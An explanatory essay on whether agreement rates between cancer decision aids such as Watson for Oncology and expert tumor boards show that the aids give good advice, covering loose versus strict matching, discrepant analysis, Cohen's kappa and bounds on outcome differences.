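# Agreement with expert choices as evidence that a decision aid gives good advice

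## Background: decision aids, agreement rates and the argument that links them to outcomes

A decision aid is software that recommends an action, such as a treatment, to a person who must decide. In medicine, that person is usually a clinician, and the software is called a clinical decision-support system. Watson for Oncology is a prominent example that IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to suggest treatments for cancer patients.

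Before a hospital relies on such advice, someone has to check whether it is good. A common method is to take cases that experts have already decided, run them through the software, and count how often its choice matches theirs. The share of matches is the agreement rate, which the medical literature calls concordance. Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020), in *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system*, define concordance as the degree to which the treatments the platform offers agree with those that a hospital's oncologists choose.

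An agreement rate measures how often a decision aid's recommendations match experts' choices, but patients and hospitals mostly want to know whether people who get the advised treatment do well. Inferring good outcomes from agreement takes an argument with several steps. People make that argument largely because it is hard to check a recommendation directly.

### Why a recommendation is harder to check than a diagnosis

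A diagnosis is a claim about what is already true of a patient, such as whether they have a tumor. A pathologist can often check it by examining tissue, and sometimes the later course of the illness shows whether it was right. Someone testing a diagnostic program can therefore wait for the answer and score the program against it.

A tissue sample cannot settle whether a treatment was the right one to recommend. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, which tested whether OpenAI's language model GPT-4 helped 92 physicians with decisions about treatment and further tests. They write that diagnosis often has a single right answer, whereas these decisions tend to have a range of acceptable ones. In their example, a two-centimeter lump is found by chance in the upper part of a lung, and the best next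 step for the same lump depends on the patient. An immediate biopsy may be best for a patient who is unlikely to come back. A patient whose health system can organize follow-up might have a scheduled biopsy, one who dislikes invasive procedures might have a scan, and one with a short life expectancy might just have repeat imaging.

Goh and colleagues ran a randomized trial of treatment decisions, but they still scored the physicians' answers against expert opinion. For each case, five experts worked out a list of reasonable answers through repeated rounds of consultation.

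There is a further difficulty, which would remain even if all patients wanted the same thing. A patient who needs a decision now gets one of the options, and only that option's result ever becomes visible. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In one version of Holland's notation, *u* is a unit (here, a patient), *t* and *c* are two treatments, and *Y* is the result of interest, say years of survival. Then Y(u, t) is how long patient *u* would live under treatment *t*, and Y(u, c) is how long the same patient would live under *c*. The effect of choosing *t* over *c* for this patient is the difference:

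Y(u, t) − Y(u, c)

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient. In an example from van Buuren's *Problem of causal inference*, a patient called Joyce gets the standard treatment and lives for another four years. If she had had a new kind of surgery instead, she would have died after one. The surgery's effect on her would have been 1 − 4 = −3 years, but an observer could record only the 4.

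People can avoid this problem in simpler cases. In Holland's example, someone flicks a light switch, sees whether the light comes on, and compares the room with how it was before. The comparison works if the result does not depend on when one looks and the earlier condition does not affect the later one. Neither assumption is safe for chemotherapy, because by the time a doctor could try the second drug, the tumor has grown or shrunk and the patient's body has already been exposed to the first.

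When doctors turn down a decision aid's advice, the medical record shows how the patient did on the doctors' treatment but not how the patient would have done on the advised one. Many agreement studies are designed so that this is true of every disagreement. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, studied patients at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok whose clinicians had chosen treatments without seeing Watson's options. Where Watson and the clinicians differed, the patient had received the clinicians' choice.

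### The terms, applied to one patient

Anna Berg, an invented patient, is 75 and has stage IIB lung cancer. Her hospital has a tumor board, a group of cancer specialists who meet to agree on treatment. Many papers call this a multidisciplinary team. The board at Manipal Hospitals in India, for example, has 12 to 15 specialists who review the most complex cases each week, according to IBM's December 2016 company post *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*.

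Berg's board chooses the chemotherapy drugs carboplatin and paclitaxel, with radiation. An evaluator compares the aid's advice with this expert decision, called the reference choice.

The evaluator then enters Berg's details into Watson for Oncology. The software returns a ranked list of treatments in three groups: "recommended" in green, "for consideration" in yellow and "not recommended" in red. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, a Korean study of stomach cancer, describes "recommended" treatments as those backed by strong evidence, "for consideration" treatments as suitable alternatives that depend on clinical judgment, and "not recommended" treatments as those with specific contraindications or strong evidence against them.

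Suppose the green option for Berg is cisplatin and paclitaxel with radiation. The board chose carboplatin, a related but different drug, so an evaluator who compares its choice with the green option alone records a discordant case, meaning that the aid and the experts chose differently. The two treatments come from the case of a real 75-year-old in the Bangkok study. The oncologists who reviewed that case found both acceptable but preferred carboplatin because it is less toxic to the kidneys, which mattered at the patient's age.

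Suppose the evaluator does the same for 200 of the board's patients, and the aid's advice matches the reference choice for 180 of them but not for the other 20, who include Berg. The agreement rate is 180/200, or 90%.

A patient's outcome is what happens to her after treatment, such as how long she lives, whether her cancer returns and whether her kidneys keep working. What counts as a good outcome depends partly on her priorities. The cancer doctor who wrote IBM's post describes a patient who asked for the best treatment that would not make her hair fall out or leave her nauseous, because her daughter's wedding was a month away.

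The board's choice of drugs is a step on the way to the outcome, and a statistic about such steps is called a process measure. The term belongs to a scheme for judging the quality of health care, which separates structure (staff, equipment, records) from process (what providers do for patients) and outcome (how patients end up). *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a page from the US government health agency AHRQ, credits the scheme to the physician and researcher Donabedian. According to the review *Do hospitalist physicians improve the quality of inpatient care delivery?*, his idea was that good structures should promote good processes, which should drive better outcomes.

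The claim that a process should improve outcomes needs evidence in each case. According to *Types of Measures Overview* from CMS, the agency that runs the US Medicare program, a process measure should have a scientific basis for the belief that the process, when done well, makes a desired outcome more likely. Giving a drug that has cut deaths in large trials would easily meet this condition.

An agreement rate is also a process measure, though an indirect one. It measures how often one choice matched another, so the 90% would be the same whether Berg died next month or lived for twenty years.

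### Why evaluators count agreement anyway

Researchers measure agreement with experts mostly because it is cheap and fast. In *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, Keikes, Medlock and colleagues (2018) timed themselves entering invented colon cancer patients into Watson. The first case took ten minutes. After 20 cases, they needed about a minute and a half for each, and Watson produced its advice within seconds. They built 190 cases, which would take roughly a day to enter at that pace.

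In a study of past patients, the hospital's files already contain both each patient's details and the reference choice, so researchers don't have to follow the patients up. The study doesn't change anyone's treatment either, so a bad recommendation cannot hurt anyone.

Outcomes take far longer to measure than agreement. Tupasela and Di Nucci write that IBM would have to trace patients over many years to learn which treatment guidelines give the best survival and the fewest recurrences. The decision aid changes in that time. Tupasela and Di Nucci point out that one published study used version 17.1 of Watson and another used version 18.9, and that IBM did not explain on its website what had changed between versions. By the end of a ten-year survival study, probably no hospital would still run the version tested. Medical practice also changes. In 2019, when the Bangkok oncologists reviewed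 treatments from 2017 and 2018, they found at least one case in which both the hospital's choice and Watson's were already out of date.

Measuring agreement is also a recognized step in the usual order of testing. Keikes and colleagues describe two stages before a clinical trial. Developers first verify that the software meets its specification, for instance by testing its rules one at a time. Clinicians then compare the software's output on a set of cases with their own assessments. Outsiders could not check Watson in the first way because they could not see its internal reasoning, so they could do little more than compare its output with an outside standard. Keikes and colleagues note that oncology has no gold standard, meaning a list of correct answers, so expert choices or the text of a guideline have to stand in for one.

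*Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of decision aids for cancer, reports agreement with specialist teams for several systems other than Watson. The figures include 93.2% for MATE, which advises on breast cancer, and 57% exact agreement for the guideline-based version of Lung Cancer Assistant.

Researchers who publish these figures often present them as an early stage of evaluation. Suwanvecho and colleagues, whose study IBM funded, wrote that long-term studies of health outcomes would ultimately have to establish a decision aid's value. Companies have relied more heavily on the figures. IBM's post called Watson's results "compelling" and reported 90% agreement with the Manipal tumor board. Tupasela and Di Nucci found that IBM advertised Watson on its website by claiming that it "agrees" with physicians in the vast majority of cases.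 A hospital manager who read that claim would presumably expect good results for patients.

### The argument from agreement to good outcomes

The reasoning behind that expectation usually stays implicit. Written out, it runs as follows:

1. The aid and the experts chose the same action in nearly all cases.
2. Those cases and places resemble the ones where people will use the aid.
3. The experts' choices lead to good outcomes.
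4. The remaining disagreements do little harm.

Therefore, following the aid leads to good outcomes.

The agreement rate goes into step 1. For Watson, it might be the 93% for breast cancer that Coiera (2018) discusses in *Journal Review*. For Berg's hospital, it is 90%, if that counts as "nearly all".

On its own, a number like this describes only 200 people whose doctors have already decided, while a hospital thinking of buying the software cares about its own future patients. Step 2 connects the two groups. It covers the mix of patients (their ages, how advanced their cancers are, what other illnesses they have) and the setting, such as which drugs a hospital can get and which guidelines its doctors follow.

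Only step 3 of the argument concerns health. It requires some reason to think that patients do well on the treatments the tumor board picks, the same kind of link that CMS asks for behind any process measure. Given that link, the 180 matches strongly support the aid, because in those cases following its advice would give the patient the same drugs and the same result as following the board's. "Good" could mean as good as any available treatment would achieve, or good enough by some lower standard. The argument can use either sense, as long as the conclusion uses the same one.

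Step 4 is about Berg and the other 19. The aid recommended cisplatin for her, but she received carboplatin, so her record can only contain her result on carboplatin. The harm in question is the difference between her results on the two drugs. In Holland's notation, with *t* for cisplatin and *c* for carboplatin, it depends on Y(u, t), which nobody observed. Someone who accepts step 4 therefore has to support it with evidence from elsewhere, perhaps trials that compared the two drugs in other patients. The harm could also be negative, since the aid's option might have been better and following the board a mistake.

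The conclusion is about what would happen to patients if their doctors followed the aid's recommendations, including when those doctors would otherwise have chosen something else.

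## How an agreement rate is counted

The best-known support for step 1 in Watson's case, agreement in nearly all cases, is the 93% agreement rate for breast cancer at the Manipal cancer center in Bengaluru, India. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's advice with the tumor board's decisions on 638 breast cancers. Four of the eleven authors worked for IBM or had retired from it.

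The same cases also give rates of 73% and 46%. The reported rate depends on what the evaluator accepts as a match and on whether the experts get a second chance to decide.

### Three rates from one study

The board had decided on treatment between 2014 and 2016, and the researchers ran the cases through Watson in 2016. They counted a match if Watson put the board's treatment in either its green "recommended" group or its yellow "for consideration" group. This is a loose match, in which the experts' choice can be anywhere on the aid's list of acceptable options. In a strict match, the aid's first recommendation must be the experts' choice.

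Coiera separated the steps that led to the paper's 93% agreement rate. In the first comparison, the treatment the board originally chose was in Watson's green group in 46% of cases. Adding the yellow group raised the rate to 73%. The researchers then asked the board to reconsider the cases that still did not match, and the rate rose to 93%. The case counts below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

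| What counts as a match | Matches out of 638 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Board's original choice is "recommended" | 293 | 46% |
| Board's original choice is "recommended" or "for consideration" | 466 | 73% |
| The same, after the board reconsidered the discordant cases | 593 | 93% |

Coiera takes 46% as the study's result, and this figure most closely matches step 1. Even 46% may be too high, since the green group could include more than one treatment for a patient. If it is right, the remaining disagreements in step 4 involve more than half of the patients instead of 7%. About half of those disagreements were mild, though, because Watson had listed the board's treatment as a suitable alternative.

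### A second look at the disagreements only

Somashekhar and colleagues had a good reason for having the board review again, in 2016, the cases where it had disagreed with Watson. The board had made some of its decisions up to two years before Watson's advice, and new drugs and guidelines had appeared in between. A board that chose the best treatment available in 2014 could therefore look wrong when compared with software run in 2016.

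But the board did not reconsider the 466 cases that already matched, so, as Coiera points out, the agreement rate could rise or stay level but could not fall. About 127 of the 172 discordant cases became matches, which brought the total number of matches to 593.

Suppose the board had also reviewed the 466 matching cases and had changed its mind in 10% of them, choosing treatments that Watson did not list. About 47 matches would have disappeared, leaving 546 out of 638, or about 86%. If it had changed its mind in 27% of them, the rate would have stayed at 73%. Nobody measured how many of the matching cases would have changed, but the share was probably smaller than the 74% of discordant cases that did, because cases where practice had moved on were more likely to be discordant.

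An agreement rate can fall when medical practice changes. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026) describe a South Korean example in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a review of 59 studies of cancer decision aids. For patients with metastatic colorectal cancer, Watson's recommendations matched the doctors' choices in 64.2% of cases before the country's insurance began to pay for biologic drugs. The rate afterwards was 20.3%, because the doctors had switched to these drugs while Watson still favored regimens without them.

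IBM drew a stronger conclusion from the Manipal review than the design allows. In its 2016 post, IBM took an earlier version of the result, a rise from 73% to 90%, as showing that Watson had stayed "up-to-speed with the science". The second review would have missed any matching cases in which Watson had fallen behind. Somashekhar and colleagues describe the review as blinded, which presumably means that the board did not see Watson's answers. Blinding would stop board members from deferring to Watson, but it would not affect which cases they reviewed again.

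Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests call this problem discrepant analysis. In the usual procedure, which Lipman and Astles (1998) describe in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, a laboratory runs each specimen through a new test and a comparison test, and uses a third test only where the first two disagree. The US Food and Drug Administration advises test makers not to revise their results this way. In its worked example, two tests agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. A third test matches the new test in eight of the nine disagreements, which raises the apparent agreement to 219 of 220, or 99.5%. Both original tests were wrong about seven of the 211 people on whom they agreed, but the laboratory never rechecks those people.

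FDA adds that settling disagreements by coin flip would also raise the apparent rate. At Manipal, flipping a coin between the board's treatment and Watson's in each of the 172 cases where they disagreed would have produced about 86 new matches and a rate of about 87%. The board's review produced more matches than a coin flip would have, so it probably contains some information about how treatment had changed, but it cannot give an agreement rate for all 638 patients.

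The remedy takes fairly little work. FDA recommends reporting the original results, and says that anyone who wants an unbiased estimate must also recheck at least some of the agreements. The Manipal board could have reviewed a random sample of, say, 100 matching cases along with the 172 discordant ones, and the researchers could then have estimated how many matches no longer held. FDA also asks that the recheck use a third test that is a true reference standard. Treatment decisions have no such standard, so the sample would have given a fair estimate only of agreement with the board's 2016 opinion.

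The practice is still used in laboratory medicine. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, a 2026 paper, reports that one agreement measure "improved to 95.3%" after discrepant results were retested. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, from the same year, also reports retesting discordant specimens but leaves the new results out of its main agreement figures.

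### How long is the list?

A longer list of acceptable options makes a loose match easier. If a patient has five possible treatments and the aid accepts three of them, a doctor who picks one at random will match the aid 60% of the time, and if the aid accepts all five, every doctor will match it. Coiera could not find out from the Manipal paper how many "for consideration" treatments Watson typically listed, so we can't tell how impressive the step from 46% to 73% was.

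In a lung cancer study by You and colleagues, most of the agreement came from the yellow group, the treatments Watson listed for consideration. Wu and colleagues describe the study as a Chinese one of 310 patients, with an overall agreement rate of 85%. Watson recommended the team's treatment in 35% of cases and listed it for consideration in another 51% (the parts add up to 86% because of rounding).

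The choice between strict and loose matching can reverse a comparison. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* breaks You's results down by cell type. For adenocarcinoma, a common type of lung cancer, about 20% of cases were strict matches and another 68% matched only loosely. For squamous cell cancer, the figures were 70% and 9%. Watson agreed with the doctors more often on adenocarcinoma if loose matches are included (88% against 79%), but far less often if only strict matches count.

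In other studies, the yellow group hardly affects the rate. In a South Korean thyroid cancer study in Wu's review, the strict and loose rates were both 77%, and in a Chinese study of liver cancer, they were 67% and 72%. But in a Chinese study of 1,301 breast cancer patients, the strict rate was 25% and the loose rate 69%. Someone who saw only the loose rates would think these three studies had similar results.

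Loose matching is still useful where several treatments are reasonable, because it shows whether an aid lists the experts' choice as one of them. But a hospital that plans to follow the aid's first recommendation needs the strict rate, and an evaluator can easily report both. Coiera suggests also reporting the median rank of the experts' choice on the list. Keikes and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no count is inadequate. In their protocol, they list every possible treatment for a case, score how the Dutch guideline's advice on each compares with Watson's from −2 to +2, and add up the scores. Such a score can distinguish a case where Watson ranks the guideline's choice second from one where Watson advises against that choice.

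How finely the evaluator divides up treatments matters just as much. Anna Berg's board chose carboplatin and the aid recommended cisplatin, so her case was discordant. It would have been a match if the evaluator had recorded only "chemotherapy with radiation". *Evaluating Treatment Plan Modifications from Surgeons' Initial Recommendations to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board*, which compares surgeons' plans for 216 patients with a tumor board's final plans, shows how large this effect can be. The board changed the aim of treatment, from cure to palliative care or the reverse, for only five patients, so agreement on the aim was nearly 98%. Yet it replaced 54 of the surgeons' plans entirely and added something to another 83, leaving little more than a third unchanged.

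### Agreement by chance

Two decision-makers who know nothing about each other will sometimes choose alike, especially when nearly every patient gets the same treatment. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate. The expected rate, p_e, is how often the two sides would match if each kept its overall share of every treatment but assigned them to patients at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance.

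The table shows three invented comparisons, each with 200 patients who either get chemotherapy or do not. The agreement rate is 90% every time.

| | Both choose chemotherapy | Only the aid does | Only the board does | Neither does | p_e | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid A | 170 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Aid B | 180 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Aid C | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

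Aid A and its board each choose chemotherapy for 180 of the 200 patients, or 90%. By chance, they would both choose it in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both reject it in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so p_e is 0.82 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Aid B recommends chemotherapy to everyone without using any patient information. It also agrees with its board 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0. Aid C's board treats only half of its patients, so a 90% agreement rate is much less likely to occur by chance.

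Real decisions can show a similar gap between percentage agreement and kappa. *Oncotype DX results increase concordance in adjuvant chemotherapy recommendations* reports how often Italian and US oncologists agreed on whether patients with early breast cancer should have chemotherapy. Two oncologists agreed in 73% of cases on average, but the average kappa was 0.47. For at least one pair it was −0.14, slightly worse than chance. *Variation Between Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards in Clinical Staging and Treatment Recommendations*, a Dutch study that uses a related version of kappa, treats values below 0.40 as poor, 0.40 to 0.75 as intermediate to good, and above 0.75 as excellent.

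Kappa needs one choice from each side, so it does not directly fit loose matching. An evaluator can make a similar correction by calculating how often a random choice would be on the aid's list. For the invented list that accepts three of five options, p_e is 0.60, and a loose rate of 85% falls to (0.85 − 0.60)/0.40, or about 0.63. This baseline is crude because doctors do not choose at random, but it penalizes long lists.

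### Which cases count, and who types them in

The 638 cancers at Manipal did not include colloid, adenocystic, tubular or secretory breast cancers, because IBM had not trained Watson to advise on them. Leaving them out is reasonable if the hospital will never use Watson for patients who have them. Coiera complains that neither the abstract nor the results section mentions the exclusion, so a reader would take the 93% to cover breast cancer in general.

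Such exclusions can move a rate by several points. In *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021) had full details for 1,738 patients from seven studies and counted 1,462 (84%) as loose matches. They classed another 110 cases as not supported by Watson and kept them in the total as failures. Dropping those 110 would have raised the rate to 90% (1,462 of 1,628). Missing information can also shrink the sample. According to Wu and colleagues, researchers testing the Dutch system Oncoguide left out 16.6% of cases because the records were too incomplete to assess. Oncoguide's agreement rates of 88% to 95% cover only the remaining cases.

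People also prepare the cases before the aid processes them. At Manipal, two senior oncology fellows read each patient's file, picked out the details Watson required and entered them by hand. Coiera suspects this was the harder part, leaving Watson an easier classification task. The Manipal paper does not report how often the two fellows would have coded the same patient the same way. If they often differed, staff at another hospital could get a different agreement rate from the same software.

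A further risk is that someone who knows which treatment the patient received might enter ambiguous details in a way that fits it. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients*, a lung cancer study, guarded against this by having a senior physician enter the data without knowing the actual treatments. The study's specialists also revisited only the discordant cases, but they did so to explain their original choices. The agreement rate was 65.8%.

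### The spread of published rates

Zhou and colleagues found a strict rate of 53% across all nine studies in their meta-analysis, which included 2,463 patients. They report a loose rate of 81.5%, but their counts by cancer stage add up to 1,522 matches among 1,807 patients, or 84%.

The Manipal review probably raised that figure too. Zhou and colleagues counted 792 matches among 890 breast cancer patients, 638 of whom came from Manipal. Manipal's first comparison found only 466 matches, which would have limited the total to 718 even if every other patient had matched, so they must have used the 93% figure. Using the first comparison instead would lower the pooled rate for all cancers from 84% to about 77%.

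In a July 2026 review, Wu and colleagues found 26 studies of Watson, with agreement rates from 23.2% to 95.8%. They judged the studies in the review too different to pool, and a closer look at the two extremes suggests they were right.

The 23.2% comes from *Gene expression assay and Watson for Oncology for optimization of treatment* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2018), a study of 95 patients with a common type of breast cancer. Doctors often use a gene test to decide which of these patients can safely skip chemotherapy. Watson could not identify those patients without the test result, so much of the disagreement came from the missing result. Its advice matched practice much better once the researchers supplied it.

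The 95.8% rate comes from 23 matches among 24 patients with ovarian cancer. With so few patients, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 99%. The same study included 42 patients with stomach cancer, and Watson's advice matched the doctors' choices for only 11.9% of them, so the lowest rate in Wu's tables is well below 23%. Some of the spread also comes from regional differences in treatment.

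The studies count agreement differently. Most of Wu's Watson studies used loose matching, but a few accepted only "recommended" treatments. One of those few, a South Korean study of 405 lung cancer patients, found 92.4% agreement. That is a much stronger result than 92.4% under loose matching would be, but a table of headline rates does not show the difference.

### How often experts agree with each other

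The natural comparison for any agreement rate is how often another group of experts would match the same reference choices. If two equally good tumor boards agree on 65% of cases, the second board would score 65% when tested against the first board's choices. An aid with the same score might be as good as a tumor board. An aid that scored 93% might have learned the first board's particular habits, or the evaluator might have counted its matches more generously.

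An agreement rate of about 65% between experts is realistic. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Multidisciplinary tumour board* (2021) reports that boards at 12 leading Japanese cancer centers each recommended treatment for 50 simulated cases. Their agreement with consensus recommendations was 62%, and was especially low for tumors with no well-defined treatment. The breast cancer oncologists who agreed in 73% of cases had a simpler choice, between chemotherapy and no chemotherapy, and they agreed in 93% after seeing the results of a gene test. Agreement between experts thus depends heavily on how difficult the cases are and how much information the experts have.

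The Manipal study also shows roughly how often one board repeats its own decisions. Watson's advice stayed the same between the two comparisons, so each of the roughly 127 new matches means the board had changed its treatment. The board repeated its earlier decision in at most about 511 of the 638 cases, or 80%. New drugs and guidelines explain some of the changes, and ordinary inconsistency may explain others. An aid that had copied the board's original decisions perfectly would have matched at most 80% of the later ones.

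Watson's 46% at Manipal looks low compared with these figures, and its 73% looks ordinary. The comparison is loose because the patients and the choices differed. It also favors Watson, which could match with any treatment on its list, while the human experts had to name one. A study could settle the question by having a second board decide the same cases and counting its matches the same way.

Some recent studies of language models report how well experts agree with each other as well as how well the model agrees with them. In *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, a 2026 study of gynecologic cancers, two raters assessed the treatment plans of a tumor board and of ChatGPT-5. Agreement between the model and the board was low, with a kappa of 0.26 by one rater's assessments and 0.33 by the other's. The raters agreed with each other far more, with a kappa of 0.76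 for the board's plans and 0.81 for the model's. But they were grading finished plans, which is probably easier than producing them, so agreement between two boards might be well below 0.76.

In the same study, ChatGPT-5's repeated answers were fully consistent in only 90 of 242 cases, and they differed most often in the choice of drugs. If an evaluator asks such a model only once per case, the agreement rate could change on the next run.

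In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model searches through years of records on patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and answers questions about them. Most of the questions were about what the records showed, not which treatment to choose. Two oncologists also answered each question separately and agreed directly in 65.2% of cases. A senior hematologist resolved most of the other cases, and the researchers dropped 6.2% of the questions. The system's answers matched the resulting consensus in 79.6% of cases.

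The 65.2% measures agreement between two raw answers, whereas the 79.6% measures agreement between one answer and a cleaned-up consensus, so the higher rate doesn't show that the system beat the oncologists. In 39% of the oncologists' disagreements that the hematologist resolved, the two answers were interchangeable. The count was also harsh on the system. In one run, it differed from the consensus on 115 questions, but the hematologist judged its answer defensible in 39 of them and found that the consensus itself was wrong in another 11.

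After setting such cases aside, Moll and colleagues found that the system made errors on 12.2% of the questions and the experts truly disagreed on 13.6%. The hematologist judged 12 of the 64 expert disagreements to be clinically significant, compared with 33 of the system's 57 errors.

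## What a given agreement rate proves about outcomes

An agreement rate contains no information about what happened to any patient, but it limits how far the aid's average outcome can be from the experts' average outcome, because the two can differ only through the cases where the aid and the experts disagree. This limit, which can be derived with a little algebra, helps with step 4 of the argument, that the remaining disagreements do little harm. Step 3, that the experts' choices lead to good outcomes, needs separate evidence.

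### The bound

Take n patients. For patient i, let E_i be the outcome under the experts' choice and A_i the outcome under the aid's choice. The difference between the two average outcomes is

(1/n) × [(A_1 − E_1) + (A_2 − E_2) + … + (A_n − E_n)]

In a share c of cases, the aid and the experts chose the same action, so A_i = E_i and the term is zero. That leaves (1 − c) × n discordant cases. Assume that no switch of action changes a case's outcome by more than D, for better or worse. Each remaining term then lies between −D and D, and dividing their sum by n gives

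|average A − average E| ≤ (1 − c) × D

At Anna Berg's hospital, c is 0.9. If switching treatments never changes a patient's survival by more than three years, average survival under the aid and average survival under the board differ by at most 0.3 years, or just under four months. If the outcome is whether a patient is alive after five years, each patient counts as 1 or 0, so D is 1 and the two survival rates differ by at most 10 percentage points.

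The same reasoning applies to accuracy. Suppose the board picks the best available treatment for 160 of its 200 patients (80%), and the aid disagrees with it on 20. In the worst case, the board is right about all 20, so the aid is right about only 140 patients (70%). In the best case, the board is wrong about all 20 and the aid picks the best treatment each time, so the aid is right about 180 (90%). The aid's accuracy could be anywhere in that range, and the agreement rate doesn't show where.

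An evaluator who knows more about the disagreements can replace this worst case with a closer estimate. The difference between the averages is exactly (1 − c) times the average effect of switching in the discordant cases. If trials suggested that the aid's choices for those 20 patients would lower their five-year survival by two percentage points on average, the loss across all 200 would be only 0.2 points. An agreement study does not measure that average effect, which is the subject of step 4.

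The 90% agreement rate is also only an estimate. With 180 matches among 200 patients, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 93%. For future patients of the same kind, a cautious evaluator would therefore use 15% rather than 10% as the share of disagreements in the formula.

### What has to match

The proof counts the difference in outcomes as zero in every matching case, which requires the aid and the experts to have chosen the same treatment. A strict match meets this condition, but a loose match may not, because the experts' choice could be third on the aid's list while a doctor who follows the aid gives the patient the first.

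In Watson's results at Manipal, the rate closest to a strict one was 46%, so outcomes could have differed in the other 54% of cases. If 80% of patients would live for five years under the board's choices, the bound puts the figure under Watson's advice between 26% and 100%, which proves almost nothing. The published 93% can't be used to narrow that range to 73% to 87%, because it relies on loose matches.

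Coarse records cause the same problem. If "chemotherapy with radiation" is enough to count Berg as a match, using the formula means assuming that cisplatin and carboplatin would have the same effect on her kidneys.

Agreement by chance doesn't change the bound. The invented aid that recommends chemotherapy to everyone has a kappa of 0 at a hospital whose board gives chemotherapy to 90% of patients. Its results there must still be within 0.1 × D of the board's, as with any aid that has 90% agreement. But if the aid were moved to a hospital that gives chemotherapy to half of its patients, its agreement rate would be 50%. A low kappa is thus mainly a reason to check step 2, that the tested cases resemble those where people will use the aid.

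### Rare, serious errors

An aid can have a high agreement rate and still seriously harm a few patients. Suppose one aid disagrees with the board in 10% of cases, and each disagreement shortens the patient's life by a week. Another disagrees in only 0.5% of cases, but each disagreement shortens the patient's life by ten years. The first aid shortens life by an average of 0.1 weeks per patient and the second by 2.6 weeks, so the aid with 99.5% agreement does 26 times as much harm as the one with 90%.

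Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe the same problem in software that learns to drive by copying an expert. On a road beside a cliff, a training method that only counts disagreements treats a slightly wrong turn of the wheel and a turn over the edge as equal errors. The software might even learn to drive straight off the cliff, because the expert's choice from then on is easy to copy (keep going straight). Ross and Bagnell propose weighting each error by the harm it is likely to cause later, and argue that even a crude estimate may help. An evaluator of a medical aid could similarly ask clinicians to grade each disagreement by its likely harm, as the hematologist in the myeloma study did.

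A review that finds no harmful recommendations doesn't rule out a low rate of harmful advice. Suppose reviewers judge none of an aid's 500 recommendations harmful. If the true rate of harmful advice is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^500, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.006. A rate of 0.6% is therefore still compatible with the review at the usual 95% confidence level. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. It puts the upper limit on an event's rate at about 3/n after n cases without the event. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to surgeons who read reports of zero complication rates, provided there are more than 30 patients.

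If the upper limit on the rate of harmful recommendations is 0.6%, an aid that advises 10,000 patients a year could give harmful advice to up to 60 of them. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 cases and find no harmful recommendations. None of the Watson studies had nearly that many cases.

Even then, the result depends on how well the reviewers can recognize harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who summarize drug studies, advises readers to ask, when a study reports no cases of harm, how thorough the search for harm was, how many patients it covered and for how long. The search in a study of past decisions is not very thorough, because reviewers can only read the rejected advice and predict whether it would have done harm.

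### When one decision leads to the next

So far, each case has been a single decision, but cancer treatment usually involves a series of them. Doctors choose drugs, see how the tumor responds and choose again, so an early choice changes the situation in which they make later ones. If Berg had received cisplatin and it had damaged her kidneys, her doctors would have made their next decision for a patient with damaged kidneys. The board's records do not cover that situation, so a study based on them could not test what the aid would have advised next.

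In imitation learning, software learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the software's extra loss, compared with the expert's, can grow with the square of the number of decisions. Suppose a task has T decisions, each of which can add at most 1 to the total loss. Let ε be the share of decisions on which the software differs from the expert, measured in the situations the expert encounters. The chance that the software departs from the expert's path at some point is at most T × ε. After that, it may face situations it never saw in training and do badly at all of the up to T remaining steps. The extra loss is therefore at most T²ε.

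Some tasks show this growth. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In testing, the program is given the correct previous item, but in use it has to rely on its own last prediction. With a 2% error rate in testing, the paper's formula gives 3.3 expected mistakes in use over 20 items, rather than 0.4, and about 38 over 100 items, rather than 2.

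The extra cost grows much more slowly if someone can repair mistakes. In another of their theorems, u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most u × T × ε, which grows only in proportion to the number of decisions. For a single decision, this is the bound from the start of the section, with u in place of D and ε in place of 1 − c. But ε must now be measured in the situations that the software's own choices lead to. In cancer care, researchers would have to follow patients whose doctors had taken the aid's advice and ask experts what they would do at each later visit.

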